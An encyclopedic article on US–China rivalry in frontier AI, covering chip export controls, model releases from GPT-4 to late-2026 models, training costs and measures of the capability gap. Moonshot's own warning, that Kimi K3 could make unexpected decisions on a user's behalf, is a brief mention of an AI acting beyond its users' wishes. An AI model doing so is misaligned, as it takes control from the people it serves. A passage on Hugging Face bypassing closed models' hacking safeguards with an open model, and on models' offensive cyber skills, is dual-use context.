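# US–China Competition in Frontier AI Since GPT-4

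## Background: language models, computing power and the technology rivalry before 2023

Companies in the United States and China build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Since 2023, these companies and their governments have competed over the models and the chips that run them. Most of the competition concerns large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The rivalry began before OpenAI, a San Francisco company, released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By then, China's national AI plan was five years old, and the US government had just cut Chinese buyers off from the best AI chips.

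### Making and running a language model

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, then trained further to answer, reason and act. The network is essentially a long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, which start out random. In the first stage, pretraining, a program feeds the network a passage and compares its prediction for the next token (a word or part of one) with the actual next token. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more likely. After hundreds of billions of tokens, the network can continue almost any text, which requires grammar, factual knowledge and some reasoning.

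A pretrained network still makes a poor assistant. It may continue a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Developers therefore train it further on sample answers from human writers, and then on people's ratings of its own answers. OpenAI made ChatGPT this way from an existing model, GPT-3.5. The result of training is a file of weights. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model, and copying the file costs almost nothing. A lab may keep the file to itself and sell access (a closed model) or publish it for download (an open-weight model).

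Compute is the computing power that goes into training or running models, and people measure it in operations, in chips or in electrical power. For pretraining there is a standard rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of weights and D the number of tokens in the training text. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, had 175 billion weights and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its pretraining took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. Running a model, which engineers call inference, takes about 2 × N operations for every token processed or generated. For GPT-3, that is 350 billion operations per token, and the total grows with the number of users.

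Language models have improved predictably as developers scaled up model size and training, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, by the political scientists Ding and Xiao (2023), relied on this pattern when it used a model's number of weights as a rough proxy for its quality. The proxy is very rough because quality also depends on the amount of training text, and on a fixed computing budget, a lab that doubles the number of weights has to halve the text. In 2022 DeepMind, Google's London-based lab, showed with a model named Chinchilla that extra training text could matter as much as extra size.

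Analysts at CSET, a Georgetown University centre for research on security and technology, describe the inputs to AI as a triad of computing power, algorithms and data. Skilled people are also an input, since they devise the algorithms, clean the text and keep thousands of chips working together for weeks. CSET's *AI Chips* argued in 2020 that software, datasets and algorithms spread too easily to control, which leaves hardware as the input for a government to restrict if it wants to hold a rival back.

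An AI chip is a processor built for the calculations of AI. The best-known kind, the graphics processing unit (GPU) from the US company Nvidia, carries out many simple calculations at once, while an ordinary processor works through them in sequence. CSET estimated that AI chips were tens to thousands of times faster and more efficient than ordinary processors for this work. It also estimated that older AI chips, whose transistors were slower and used more power, had a total cost at least ten times that of state-of-the-art ones. A leading training run could already take a month and cost $100 million, so a lab without current chips could hardly stay at the frontier, meaning at or near the highest general capability of the day.

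Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. SuperGLUE, for instance, tests English comprehension. The scores deserve some suspicion because labs often report their own. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) also warn in *Beyond DeepSeek* that many benchmarks do not measure exactly what their makers claim.

### Why two governments came to care

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. In DigiChina's English version, *Full Translation* (2017), the cabinet calls AI "a new focus of international competition". China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some technologies by 2025, and be the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. The cabinet also aimed for the core AI industry to reach 150 billion yuan by 2020 and 1 trillion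 by 2030.

In its plan, the cabinet claimed that China led the world in speech and image recognition, but conceded that the country lacked high-end chips and major original results in basic theory and core algorithms, and had far too few top researchers. Triolo and Goodrich (2018) pointed out in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* that the big technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the state set any targets.

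In the document, the State Council describes AI as a new engine of economic development, wants it to raise "national defense strength", and calls for civilian and military researchers to share results with each other. American analysts call this policy military-civil fusion, and it did much to shape the US response. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its best processors to Chinese military supercomputing centres. According to *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an October 2022 analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, the centres kept buying the same processors through shell companies. A ban on sales to military buyers alone achieves little if civilian buyers pass the chips to the military.

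The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that writes export rules, gave the US government's reasons in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). It said China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to develop weapons of mass destruction, speed up military decisions, improve autonomous weapons and surveil its own citizens. This is one side's case, published the day it announced the controls, but Chinese records lend it some support. CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls* notes that procurement records show the Chinese government and military openly sought US chips for years, for use in surveillance systems and military supercomputers. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) notes that US policy since 2018 has also aimed to sustain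 American leadership in chips and AI and to slow the growth of Chinese competitors.

### Huawei and the reach of American tools

The first big test of US leverage concerned telephone networks. In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, which bars anyone from sending American goods or technology to a listed company without a government licence. The department described Huawei as the world's largest producer of telecommunications equipment (US Department of Commerce, 2019) and based the listing on an indictment that accused the company of breaking US sanctions on Iran. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) extended the measure to 68 Huawei affiliates outside the United States and stated that licence applications would normally be refused.

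The Entity List restrictions did not cover chips that Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon designed with American software and had foreign factories make on American machines, because the finished chips counted as foreign goods. The US Department of Commerce closed this gap in May 2020. Its new rule, described in *Commerce Addresses Huawei's Efforts to Undermine Entity List*, required a US licence for chips made abroad to a Huawei design if the factory used certain American equipment. Huawei could still buy chips designed by other firms, so in August 2020 the department extended the rule to any chip that relied on US technology and was bound for Huawei. According to CSIS, HiSilicon dropped out of the market for several years.

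The rule worked because every advanced chip factory, including those in China, needed American equipment. In April 2020, Khan and Flynn found in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* that firms from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands held over 90 percent of the world market for chipmaking tools, while China held about 2 percent. The most important tools were extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them, and it spent 17 years and €6 billion bringing the technology to market. The Dutch government had recently declined to renew ASML's licence to ship an EUV machine to China, and none has ever gone there, according to IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*.

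Beijing had recognised this weakness by 2014, when it adopted a policy to build a world-leading chip industry by 2030. Khan and Flynn put the planned spending at $150 billion over ten years. The spending expanded capacity more than it improved quality. Chinese firms owned 15 percent of the world's chipmaking capacity by 2020, but only 3 percent when Khan and Flynn gave more weight to advanced chips. The country's leading chipmaker, SMIC, received subsidies worth over 40 percent of its revenue, compared with 1 to 3 percent at Intel, Samsung and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. It could make small quantities of 14-nanometre chips, about five years behind the leaders (lower numbers mean smaller transistors and a more advanced process). CSIS, which counted from mass production, later put SMIC eight years behind Intel.

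Khan and Flynn wanted the three tool-making countries to use this dependence, and Washington soon began to do so. In December 2020 it added SMIC to the Entity List, though on milder terms than Huawei. Exporters could expect to be refused a licence only for equipment uniquely needed to make chips at 10 nanometres and below, which SMIC was not yet making, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *BIS adds 70+ entities to Entity List, including many in China*. A Commerce official, quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 77 Entities to Entity List, Including China's SMIC* (2020), called the measure "a forward-looking technology redline".

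Until October 2022, the United States had mostly acted against one company at a time. On 7 October, the Biden administration imposed countrywide restrictions, requiring licences for sales to China of high-end AI chips and the tools for making advanced chips. Nvidia alone then accounted for an estimated 95 percent of AI chip sales in China. CSIS noted that US policy had traditionally sought to stay two generations ahead in chip technology, whereas officials now meant to push Chinese chipmaking below the level it had already reached. Borrowing a phrase from Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, officials said the new approach was to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" (Arnold & Porter, 2022).

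### Who had large models in November 2022

Chinese developers were already building large language models before ChatGPT came out. Ding and Xiao reviewed 26 large Chinese models from 2020 to 2022, most of them for language and some for images or video. Several of the language models were nearly as large as GPT-3 or larger.

| Model | Release | Developers | Weights | Chips used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
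| PanGu-α | April 2021 | Huawei, Recurrent AI, Peking University, Peng Cheng Lab | 207 billion | 2,048 Huawei Ascend 910 |
| Yuan 1.0 | October 2021 | Inspur | 245 billion | 2,128 GPUs, maker not stated |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | December 2021 | Baidu, Peng Cheng Lab | 260 billion | Nvidia V100 and Huawei Ascend 910 |
| GLM-130B | August 2022 | Tsinghua University, Beijing Academy of AI, Zhipu AI | 130 billion | 96 Nvidia A100 |

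The Chinese state was more involved in developing language models than Western governments were. Two government-sponsored institutions, Peng Cheng Lab and the Beijing Academy of AI, brought companies and universities together and supplied computing power. The chips were mostly American, and only three of the 26 teams explicitly said they had trained without Nvidia's.

These models were less impressive than their size suggested. Huawei's PanGu-α was larger than GPT-3, but the team stopped training it after 40 billion tokens, so it received only a little over a fifth of GPT-3's training compute. Alibaba planned to train its model PLUG for 120 days but stopped after 35. Alibaba's M6-10T had 10 trillion weights, but each input passes through only a small part of the network, and by Ding and Xiao's figures its training took less than 2 percent of the operations that GPT-3's did. WuDao 2.0, from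 the Beijing Academy, was a family of separate models, though English-language reporters hailed it as the largest language model ever. No paper clearly described the version with 1.75 trillion weights.

By its own count, Inspur used about 12 percent more compute to train Yuan 1.0 than OpenAI used for GPT-3. Baidu's researchers estimated that ERNIE 3.0 Titan used about as much as GPT-3, but Ding and Xiao's table of models lists less than a seventh of that amount, which shows how imprecise the records are. By late 2022, however, GPT-3 was an outdated standard of comparison. Google's PaLM, released that April, had 540 billion weights and was trained on 780 billion tokens. By the rule of thumb above, its training took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, six or seven times as many as Yuan 1.0's.

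Ding and Xiao nevertheless concluded in April 2023 that the best Chinese models were "not far behind" the Western state of the art. Benchmark results supported this conclusion, since an English version of Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 had set a record on SuperGLUE in 2021. But the gap seems larger when measured by training compute.

Observers' expectations of China in AI swung considerably in the years before 2023. *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence* (Vanian, 2019) reported that in the summer of 2019, conventional wisdom had China close to leading the world in AI. Jeffrey Ding, then at Oxford, was already calling this an exaggeration. Graham Allison of Harvard and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, later wrote a report titled "Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?". An article in China Leadership Monitor objected that such assessments overrated the Chinese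 challenge by putting too much weight on research and innovation.

By the end of 2022, views of China's prospects had become more pessimistic. Khan and Flynn had predicted that China would find it nearly impossible to develop or keep advanced chip factories without foreign tools. CSIS called the October export controls a devastating blow to China's makers of advanced chips, but said nobody yet knew how much equipment they had stockpiled. OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month, but did not offer its services in China. Commentators there asked why China had not made the breakthrough itself, five years after the government's AI plan. In March 2023 the science minister, Wang Zhigang, conceded that "China must wait" for results like ChatGPT's, in remarks quoted in The Nation's *China's Race to Become an AI Superpower*.

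## Model releases since GPT-4 and what each one changed

A lab releases a model when it lets outsiders use it, through an app or paid service or by publishing the weights. Labs often release a model in steps. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, opened Kimi K3 to customers in mid-July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou lab that grew out of a hedge fund, previewed its V4 models in April 2026 and finished the official versions that summer. The table lists the earliest public step for each model.

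A release can matter to the other country in one or more of four ways. It can show rival labs what is possible, so they know the effort is worthwhile; give them something usable, such as weights or a working method; win users; or prompt a government to act. GPT-4 showed rival labs a great deal about what was possible but gave them almost nothing they could use, while Alibaba's Qwen models have done roughly the opposite.

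| First release | Model | Lab | Number of weights | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Llama | Meta | 65 billion | Approved researchers only, then leaked |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | Undisclosed | Closed |
| March 2023 | Ernie Bot | Baidu | Undisclosed | Closed |
| May 2023 | PaLM 2 | Google | 340 billion (press reports) | Closed |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek | 671 billion | Open |
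| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 671 billion | Open |
| April 2025 | Qwen3 | Alibaba | 235 billion | Open |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 1 trillion | Open |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 1.6 trillion | Open |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | Undisclosed | Closed |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 744 billion | Open |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | OpenAI | Undisclosed | Closed |
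| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 2.8 trillion | Open from 27 July |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Undisclosed | Closed |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Undisclosed | Closed |
| October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 2.8 trillion | Open from early November |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | OpenAI | Undisclosed | Closed |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Neon | Google | Undisclosed | Closed |

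### GPT-4, Ernie Bot and PaLM 2

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The company published test results but not the model's size, training data or methods. Other labs learned that a model much better than GPT-3.5 was possible, but very little about how to build one. For about a year, no lab clearly surpassed GPT-4.

Baidu presented Ernie Bot two days later. Its chief executive, Robin Li, showed recorded demonstrations instead of a live one, and Baidu's Hong Kong shares fell by as much as 10 percent that day. The public gained access on 31 August, when regulators cleared the service under new Chinese rules on generative AI. Baidu faced only domestic competition because OpenAI did not serve China, and it reported more than 100 million users by the end of the year. Ernie Bot gave other labs nothing to build on and showed them nothing that OpenAI had not already demonstrated.

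Google released PaLM 2 in May 2023 and used it to run its Bard chatbot. According to press reports, the model had 340 billion weights, fewer than the first PaLM, and was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens of text, more than four times as many. By the rule of thumb from the previous section, those figures imply about 7 × 10²⁴ training operations, nearly three times PaLM's. The release showed that OpenAI had a serious American competitor, but it changed little in China, where Bard was not available.

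Governments responded more to this first wave of models as a whole than to any one model. The Chinese rules that delayed Ernie Bot took effect in August 2023. In October, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to report their largest training runs.

### Llama, the models built on it, and Qwen

Meta had released Llama a few weeks before GPT-4. It offered the weights only to approved researchers, but someone leaked them within days. On 13 March a Stanford team published Alpaca, a small Llama model that it had trained further on 52,000 sample answers, using less than $100 of computing. In July Meta released Llama 2, which anyone could download and, with some restrictions, use commercially.

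Chinese developers built on Llama in two ways. Some took Meta's weights and trained them further, often to improve the models' Chinese. Others borrowed only the design and trained new weights. 01.AI, a Beijing start-up, took the second approach with Yi-34B in November 2023, and agreed to restore Meta's names for two components after outside developers noticed that it had changed them. DeepSeek's first general language model, released the same month, also followed Llama's design closely. Using a proven design saves a new lab months of trial and error, though it still needs chips, training text and engineers. Although Llama was weaker than GPT-4, it probably helped Chinese labs more.

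Alibaba began publishing Qwen weights in August 2023 and became a supplier of open-weight models. No single Qwen release caused a shock, but Alibaba steadily released models in many sizes (Qwen2.5 came in seven, the smallest with half a billion parameters) and increased their training text from 18 trillion tokens for Qwen2.5 to 36 trillion for Qwen3. In January 2025, its domestic competitor DeepSeek built four of its six small reasoning models on Qwen and the other two on Llama, according to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Alibaba kept some of its strongest models closed, including Qwen3.7-Max in May 2026.

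### DeepSeek V3 and the $5.6 million

DeepSeek published V3 at the end of December 2024. In DeepSeek's own tests, the model performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. V3 is a mixture of experts, a network with many parallel sub-networks, of which only a few process each token. It has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token, so it needs about an eighteenth of the arithmetic of a conventional network that size. DeepSeek also did much of the calculation with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster to process.

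DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) itemises the training in hours of use of one chip, the Nvidia H800:

2,664,000 (pretraining) + 119,000 (training on longer texts) + 5,000 (post-training) = 2,788,000 chip-hours

2,788,000 chip-hours × $2 per hour = $5,576,000

The $2 is an assumed rental price, but the hours can be checked against other figures in DeepSeek's report. Training took 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, and V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion, which makes 2,664,000 chip-hours, or about 54 days on the lab's 2,048 chips. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied general formulas to V3 and predicted about 2.5 million chip-hours, close enough to conclude that DeepSeek's design still followed the known scaling laws. With 37 billion active weights, the rule of thumb gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a third more than Google used for PaLM in 2022.

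So the number is probably right, but it covers only one training run. DeepSeek stated that it excluded earlier research and experiments on the design, the algorithms and the data. The table also omits salaries and the cost of buying the chips, which a lab has to buy before the run and keep busy after it. At the same $2 an hour, a year's use of 2,048 chips comes to about $36 million. DeepSeek also trained V3 partly on the reasoning of a model from its R1 series, which was not yet public. The 5,000 hours of post-training can hardly include the time spent making that model, since one member of the series, R1-Zero, took 101,000 hours by itself.

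Many readers, including researchers, took the $5.6 million as the cost of creating a frontier model, or even of DeepSeek's whole effort. *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models across academic disciplines, compares the figure with estimates of $50–100 million for GPT-4. OpenAI never itemised that cost, so nobody can say whether the estimates cover the same things, and GPT-4 was 21 months older. Others wrongly rejected the figure. In an example from *DeepResearchEval* (2026), an AI fact-checker dismissed it as an outside estimate that DeepSeek had never reported, although it appears in the lab's own table.

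A fairer comparison is with Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from July 2024. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Meta used 30.84 million chip-hours, on better chips, to train a model no stronger than V3. DeepSeek needed an eleventh of that. This large reduction came from engineering that the lab described publicly, but it does not mean that DeepSeek could do without good hardware. Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had said that the problem was the bans on advanced chips, never money.

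### R1 and the "Sputnik moment"

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. Six days later the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment". The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, and within a year Congress had created NASA and approved large sums for science education. The comparison therefore implies that China had beaten the United States to a milestone and that the United States would mobilise in response.

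In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI hid most of this reasoning from users and did not explain how it had trained the model. DeepSeek later released its own reasoning model, R1, and published both the weights and a working training method.

The method is simpler than many researchers had expected. DeepSeek took V3 as it stood after pretraining and gave it mathematics problems, programming tasks and other questions with checkable answers. For each question, the model produced 16 attempts. A program rewarded correct results and the required layout and ignored the quality of the reasoning. The algorithm then compared each attempt with the rest of its group:

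A = (r − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Here r is the reward for one attempt. Suppose a correct answer earns one point and 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an A of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training adjusts the weights to make attempts with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If all 16 attempts are right or all 16 are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question.

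After 10,400 training steps, the accuracy of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, had risen from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its answers had also grown much longer, because it increasingly checked its work and started again when something failed. The new finding was that the model learned to do this without human-written reasoning to imitate. Its answers were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek made R1 using a few thousand readable examples and further rounds of training. The paper *DeepSeek-R1* puts the whole process at 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000, on top of the cost of V3.

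V3's cost had been public for a month before the market reacted, and investors had paid it little attention. They sold on Monday 27 January, by which time DeepSeek's free chatbot had reached the top of Apple's US app rankings. Nvidia lost 17 percent of its value that day, close to $600 billion. The sellers reasoned that American companies would need far fewer chips if a leading model cost $6 million, but this reasoning relied on the misreading of the V3 figure. American technology shares soon recovered after OpenAI, Anthropic and others announced multibillion-dollar investments, according to InternetUA's *Китайська модель Kimi K3 від Moonshot AI обвалила акції чипмейкерів США* (2026), which is based on Wall Street Journal reporting.

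Washington reacted quickly to DeepSeek's R1, but it did little compared with its response to Sputnik in 1958. President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry. The US Navy and the state of Texas banned DeepSeek's app from official use, and members of both parties introduced a bill to keep it off federal devices. In April 2025 the government began to require licences for Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, but officials had discussed that step before R1 appeared. The largest American project of January 2025, the $500 billion Stargate data-centre plan, was a private venture, and its backers announced it the day after R1's release, too soon to be a response.

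R1's effect on other labs lasted longer. Other developers could now copy its training method and run its six smaller models on modest hardware. Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the company needed a different approach to open models, and in August 2025 it published the weights of a language model for the first time since GPT-2 in 2019. R1 came closer than any other release before 2026 to doing all four things at once. "Sputnik" is still a poor name for it, because R1 showed that China was still behind, though by less than many Americans had assumed.

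### Kimi K2, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2

R1's success might have been luck, and the next Chinese releases were a test of that. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, had a trillion weights, about 50% more than V3. It caused no stock market panic, and its importance became clear only when American companies started building products on its successors, much as Chinese start-ups had borrowed from Meta in 2023. Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool, based its Composer 2.5 model (May 2026) on Kimi K2.5, and Cognition built its SWE-1.7 coding model (July 2026) on Kimi K2.7.

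DeepSeek previewed V4-Pro on 24 April 2026. The model has 1.6 trillion weights, of which 49 billion are active, and was trained on 32 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, training took 9.4 × 10²⁴ operations, almost three times as many as for V3. DeepSeek was the lab best known for efficient training, and it used its efficiency gains to train a larger model. This is some evidence against the popular view in early 2025 that clever design had made compute unimportant. V4 was useful to anyone who wanted the weights, but it did not cause a shock like the one R1 caused in January 2025, which was the precedent investors turned to when Kimi K3 came out three months after V4.

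Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, which had helped to develop GLM-130B in 2022, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. In July, hackers attacked Hugging Face, the American company whose website hosts most open-weight models. Hugging Face tried to use commercial American models in its defence, but their safeguards against hacking blocked the work, so it turned to a Chinese model released in June. *As China advances in AI, Trump faces a new test*, Duncan's analysis for the Washington Post, does not name the model, but the description fits GLM-5.2. The Chinese model was more useful for this work than stronger closed models because Hugging Face could run it without anyone's permission.

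The episode also shows why governments had started to take an interest, since a model that helps defenders without restrictions will also help attackers. Clark reports in *Import AI 465* that the UK government's AI Security Institute tested the hacking skills of GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro and found them level with those of closed models only four to seven months older. Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training centre, told Duncan that by the end of 2026 a Chinese open-weight model would equal Anthropic's Mythos, whose hacking abilities had alarmed officials that year.

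### Kimi K3

GLM-5.2 was the strongest open-weight model for only about a month. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, Kimi K3 then overtook it, along with many closed models. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token. Moonshot claimed that these and other changes made K3 about 2.5 times as compute-efficient as K2. Moonshot also reported that, late in development, an early version of K3 did most of the team's work on kernels, the low-level programs that run on AI chips.

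Moonshot AI conceded in *Kimi K3* (2026) that the model still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with a "noticeable gap in user experience", and warned that it could make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf. Outside testers broadly agreed with that ranking. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, first placed K3 third in the world, and by the time the weights came out it stood fourth, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. K3 was also the first open-weight model to lead the Arena ranking for web development. Clark thought K3 had closed much of the gap but found it brittle, and suspected that Moonshot had tuned it to the benchmarks. He is a co-founder of Anthropic, a direct competitor, but users of open-weight models have made similar complaints for years.

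Investors reacted much as they had to R1. Tony Sycamore, an analyst at the broker IG, calculated that estimates of OpenAI's and Anthropic's value had fallen by a combined $314 billion, according to *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026). Shares in the Chinese chipmaker SMIC rose by as much as 5.4 percent, although nobody outside Moonshot knew which chips the company had used. The Taiwanese broadcaster SETN (三立新聞網), in *費半跌落熊市的元兇！揭密中國最強AI模型Kimi K3* (2026), blamed K3 for pushing the main index of American-listed chip shares into a bear market, by convention a fall of 20 percent from the last peak. K3 can't explain the whole fall. The index lost about 10 percent in the week of the launch, according to InternetUA, so roughly half of the decline must have come before that week, and K3 appeared only towards the end of it.

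Moonshot priced K3 as a premium product, at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The company promised near-frontier performance at a fraction of the cost, but SETN reported that K3 cost 60 percent as much as the top American models, and The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) called the cost only slightly lower. A moderate discount can still be enough for routine work. The delivery company DoorDash was already sending its hardest tasks to Anthropic's models and easier ones to Moonshot's.

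Demand soon exceeded what Moonshot could supply. On the Sunday after the launch, it stopped accepting new subscribers to keep enough computing power for existing ones. This shortage gives little reason to think that chips have lost their value. Liu (2026), in *Another 'DeepSeek moment'?*, found analysts who expected demand for compute to keep rising, as it had after R1. Publishing the weights took some of the load off Moonshot because other companies could now run the model, but they needed a lot of hardware to do so. The files take up 1.56 terabytes, as Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, and Moonshot recommended at least 64 AI chips.

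Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8, with 2.4 trillion weights, in the same week that K3 launched. Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the American lead had "seemingly" shrunk from months to weeks, though this was more an impression than a measurement. The article appeared in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns. K3 prompted debate in Washington, but a week after the launch the administration had announced no measure against it. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said that several parts of the government were studying how China spread its AI. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, argued that the real danger was domestic regulation, and other influential figures close to the president warned against blocking the Chinese models. In *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM*, the Beijing Municipal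 Government presented K3 as a local achievement close to the best closed models.

### K3.1 Pro and the American models of late 2026

Moonshot followed with Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. It kept K3 as the base and spent far more compute on post-training, using reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. R1 had made this approach public, and Moonshot applied it on a much larger scale. Moonshot also cut the price by a third, to half that of Claude Opus 5.5. It removed hacking material from the training data before publishing the weights, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Anyone can modify an open-weight model after downloading it, so the developer has to take such precautions before release.

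K3.1 Pro ranked second on Artificial Analysis's index, behind Claude Opus 5.5 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Willison (2026) observed in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that no open-weight model had ranked so high before. But K3.1 Pro ranked only 13th on Agent Arena, which draws on people's real working sessions, according to the Chinese site IT Home (问舟, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, 2026). Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, also noted allegations that influencers had taken money to promote the model, so some of the early enthusiasm should be discounted.

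Kimi K3.1 Pro soon lost its second place on the index. Google released Gemini 4 Carbon to selected users on 28 October, and it took first place. A week later, Moonshot AI published the K3.1 Pro weights on Hugging Face (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, and Google released Gemini 4 Neon, about three weeks after Carbon. OpenAI had led for about a year with GPT-4, but by late 2026 a leading model was likely to stay ahead for only a few weeks.

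All of these American models are closed, so Chinese labs can aim to match them, as they did with GPT-4, but can't work with their weights. The American models have also drawn firmer government action than any Chinese release. Duncan reports that in the summer of 2026, US officials held back the newest ones for several weeks because they feared that hackers would get hold of them. K3 came out during that dispute, and US officials had no power to delay it.

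## What it means to be ahead, and how the gap is measured

Estimates of how far China trails the United States in AI differ widely. In May 2026, a US government testing centre put DeepSeek V4-Pro about eight months behind the best American models. In July, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported that analysts thought Kimi K3 could narrow the gap to weeks. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gave a range of 3 to 12 months, according to the Chinese translation in 虎嗅网's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026). In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at about 3 percent but did not express it in months. Some of these analysts measured different things, while others used different tests to measure the same thing.

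### Score gaps, time lags and unreleased models

A gap in score is the difference between two models' results on the same scale. A capability lag is the time it takes a follower's model to reach a given level after a leading model has reached it. One can change without the other. If American labs start improving faster while Chinese labs stay six months behind, the gap in score grows but the lag stays the same.

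In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) distinguishes backward lag from forward lag. Backward lag is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. Forward lag is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level, so it is a forecast until the follower gets there. Most published estimates are of backward lag, because anyone can calculate it from scores and release dates.

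The backward lag grows by one day each day between a follower's releases. A figure taken on release day therefore makes the follower look closer to the leader, and is usually lower than an average over all days.

Public measures also leave out models that a lab is using but has not released. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before anyone could buy access to it. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and selected partners had it from 7 April. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 puts at about the same level, to the public on 9 June. Anthropic may therefore have been up to three and a half months ahead of what its public releases showed. Chinese labs also test their models privately, so only the difference between the two countries' delays adds to the American lead. scaling01 guesses that longer safety testing in the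 United States could add about a month.

### The US government's tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. From the results, it fits one number for each model's ability, θ, and one for each task's difficulty, δ. The probability that a model solves a task is then:

p = σ(θ − δ) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

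A model whose ability θ equals a task's difficulty δ succeeds half the time. The odds of success, p ÷ (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ), so a more able model's odds are higher by the same factor on every task. CAISI converts θ to a scale on which a 200-point increase triples the odds.

In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4-Pro, CAISI (2026) gave GPT-5.5 1260 points and V4-Pro 800, each with a margin of error of 28. The difference is 460 points:

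3^(460 ÷ 200) = 3^2.3 ≈ 12.5

If V4-Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. GPT-5.5's odds on the same task are about 12.5 to 1, so it succeeds 12.5 ÷ 13.5 ≈ 93 percent of the time. The gap almost disappears on a task that V4-Pro solves 95 percent of the time, because GPT-5.5 solves it more than 99 percent of the time. If V4-Pro solves a task only 5 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 solves it about 40 percent of the time.

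Easy tests therefore hide a large difference in ability. CAISI's scores fit this pattern (all figures are percentages):

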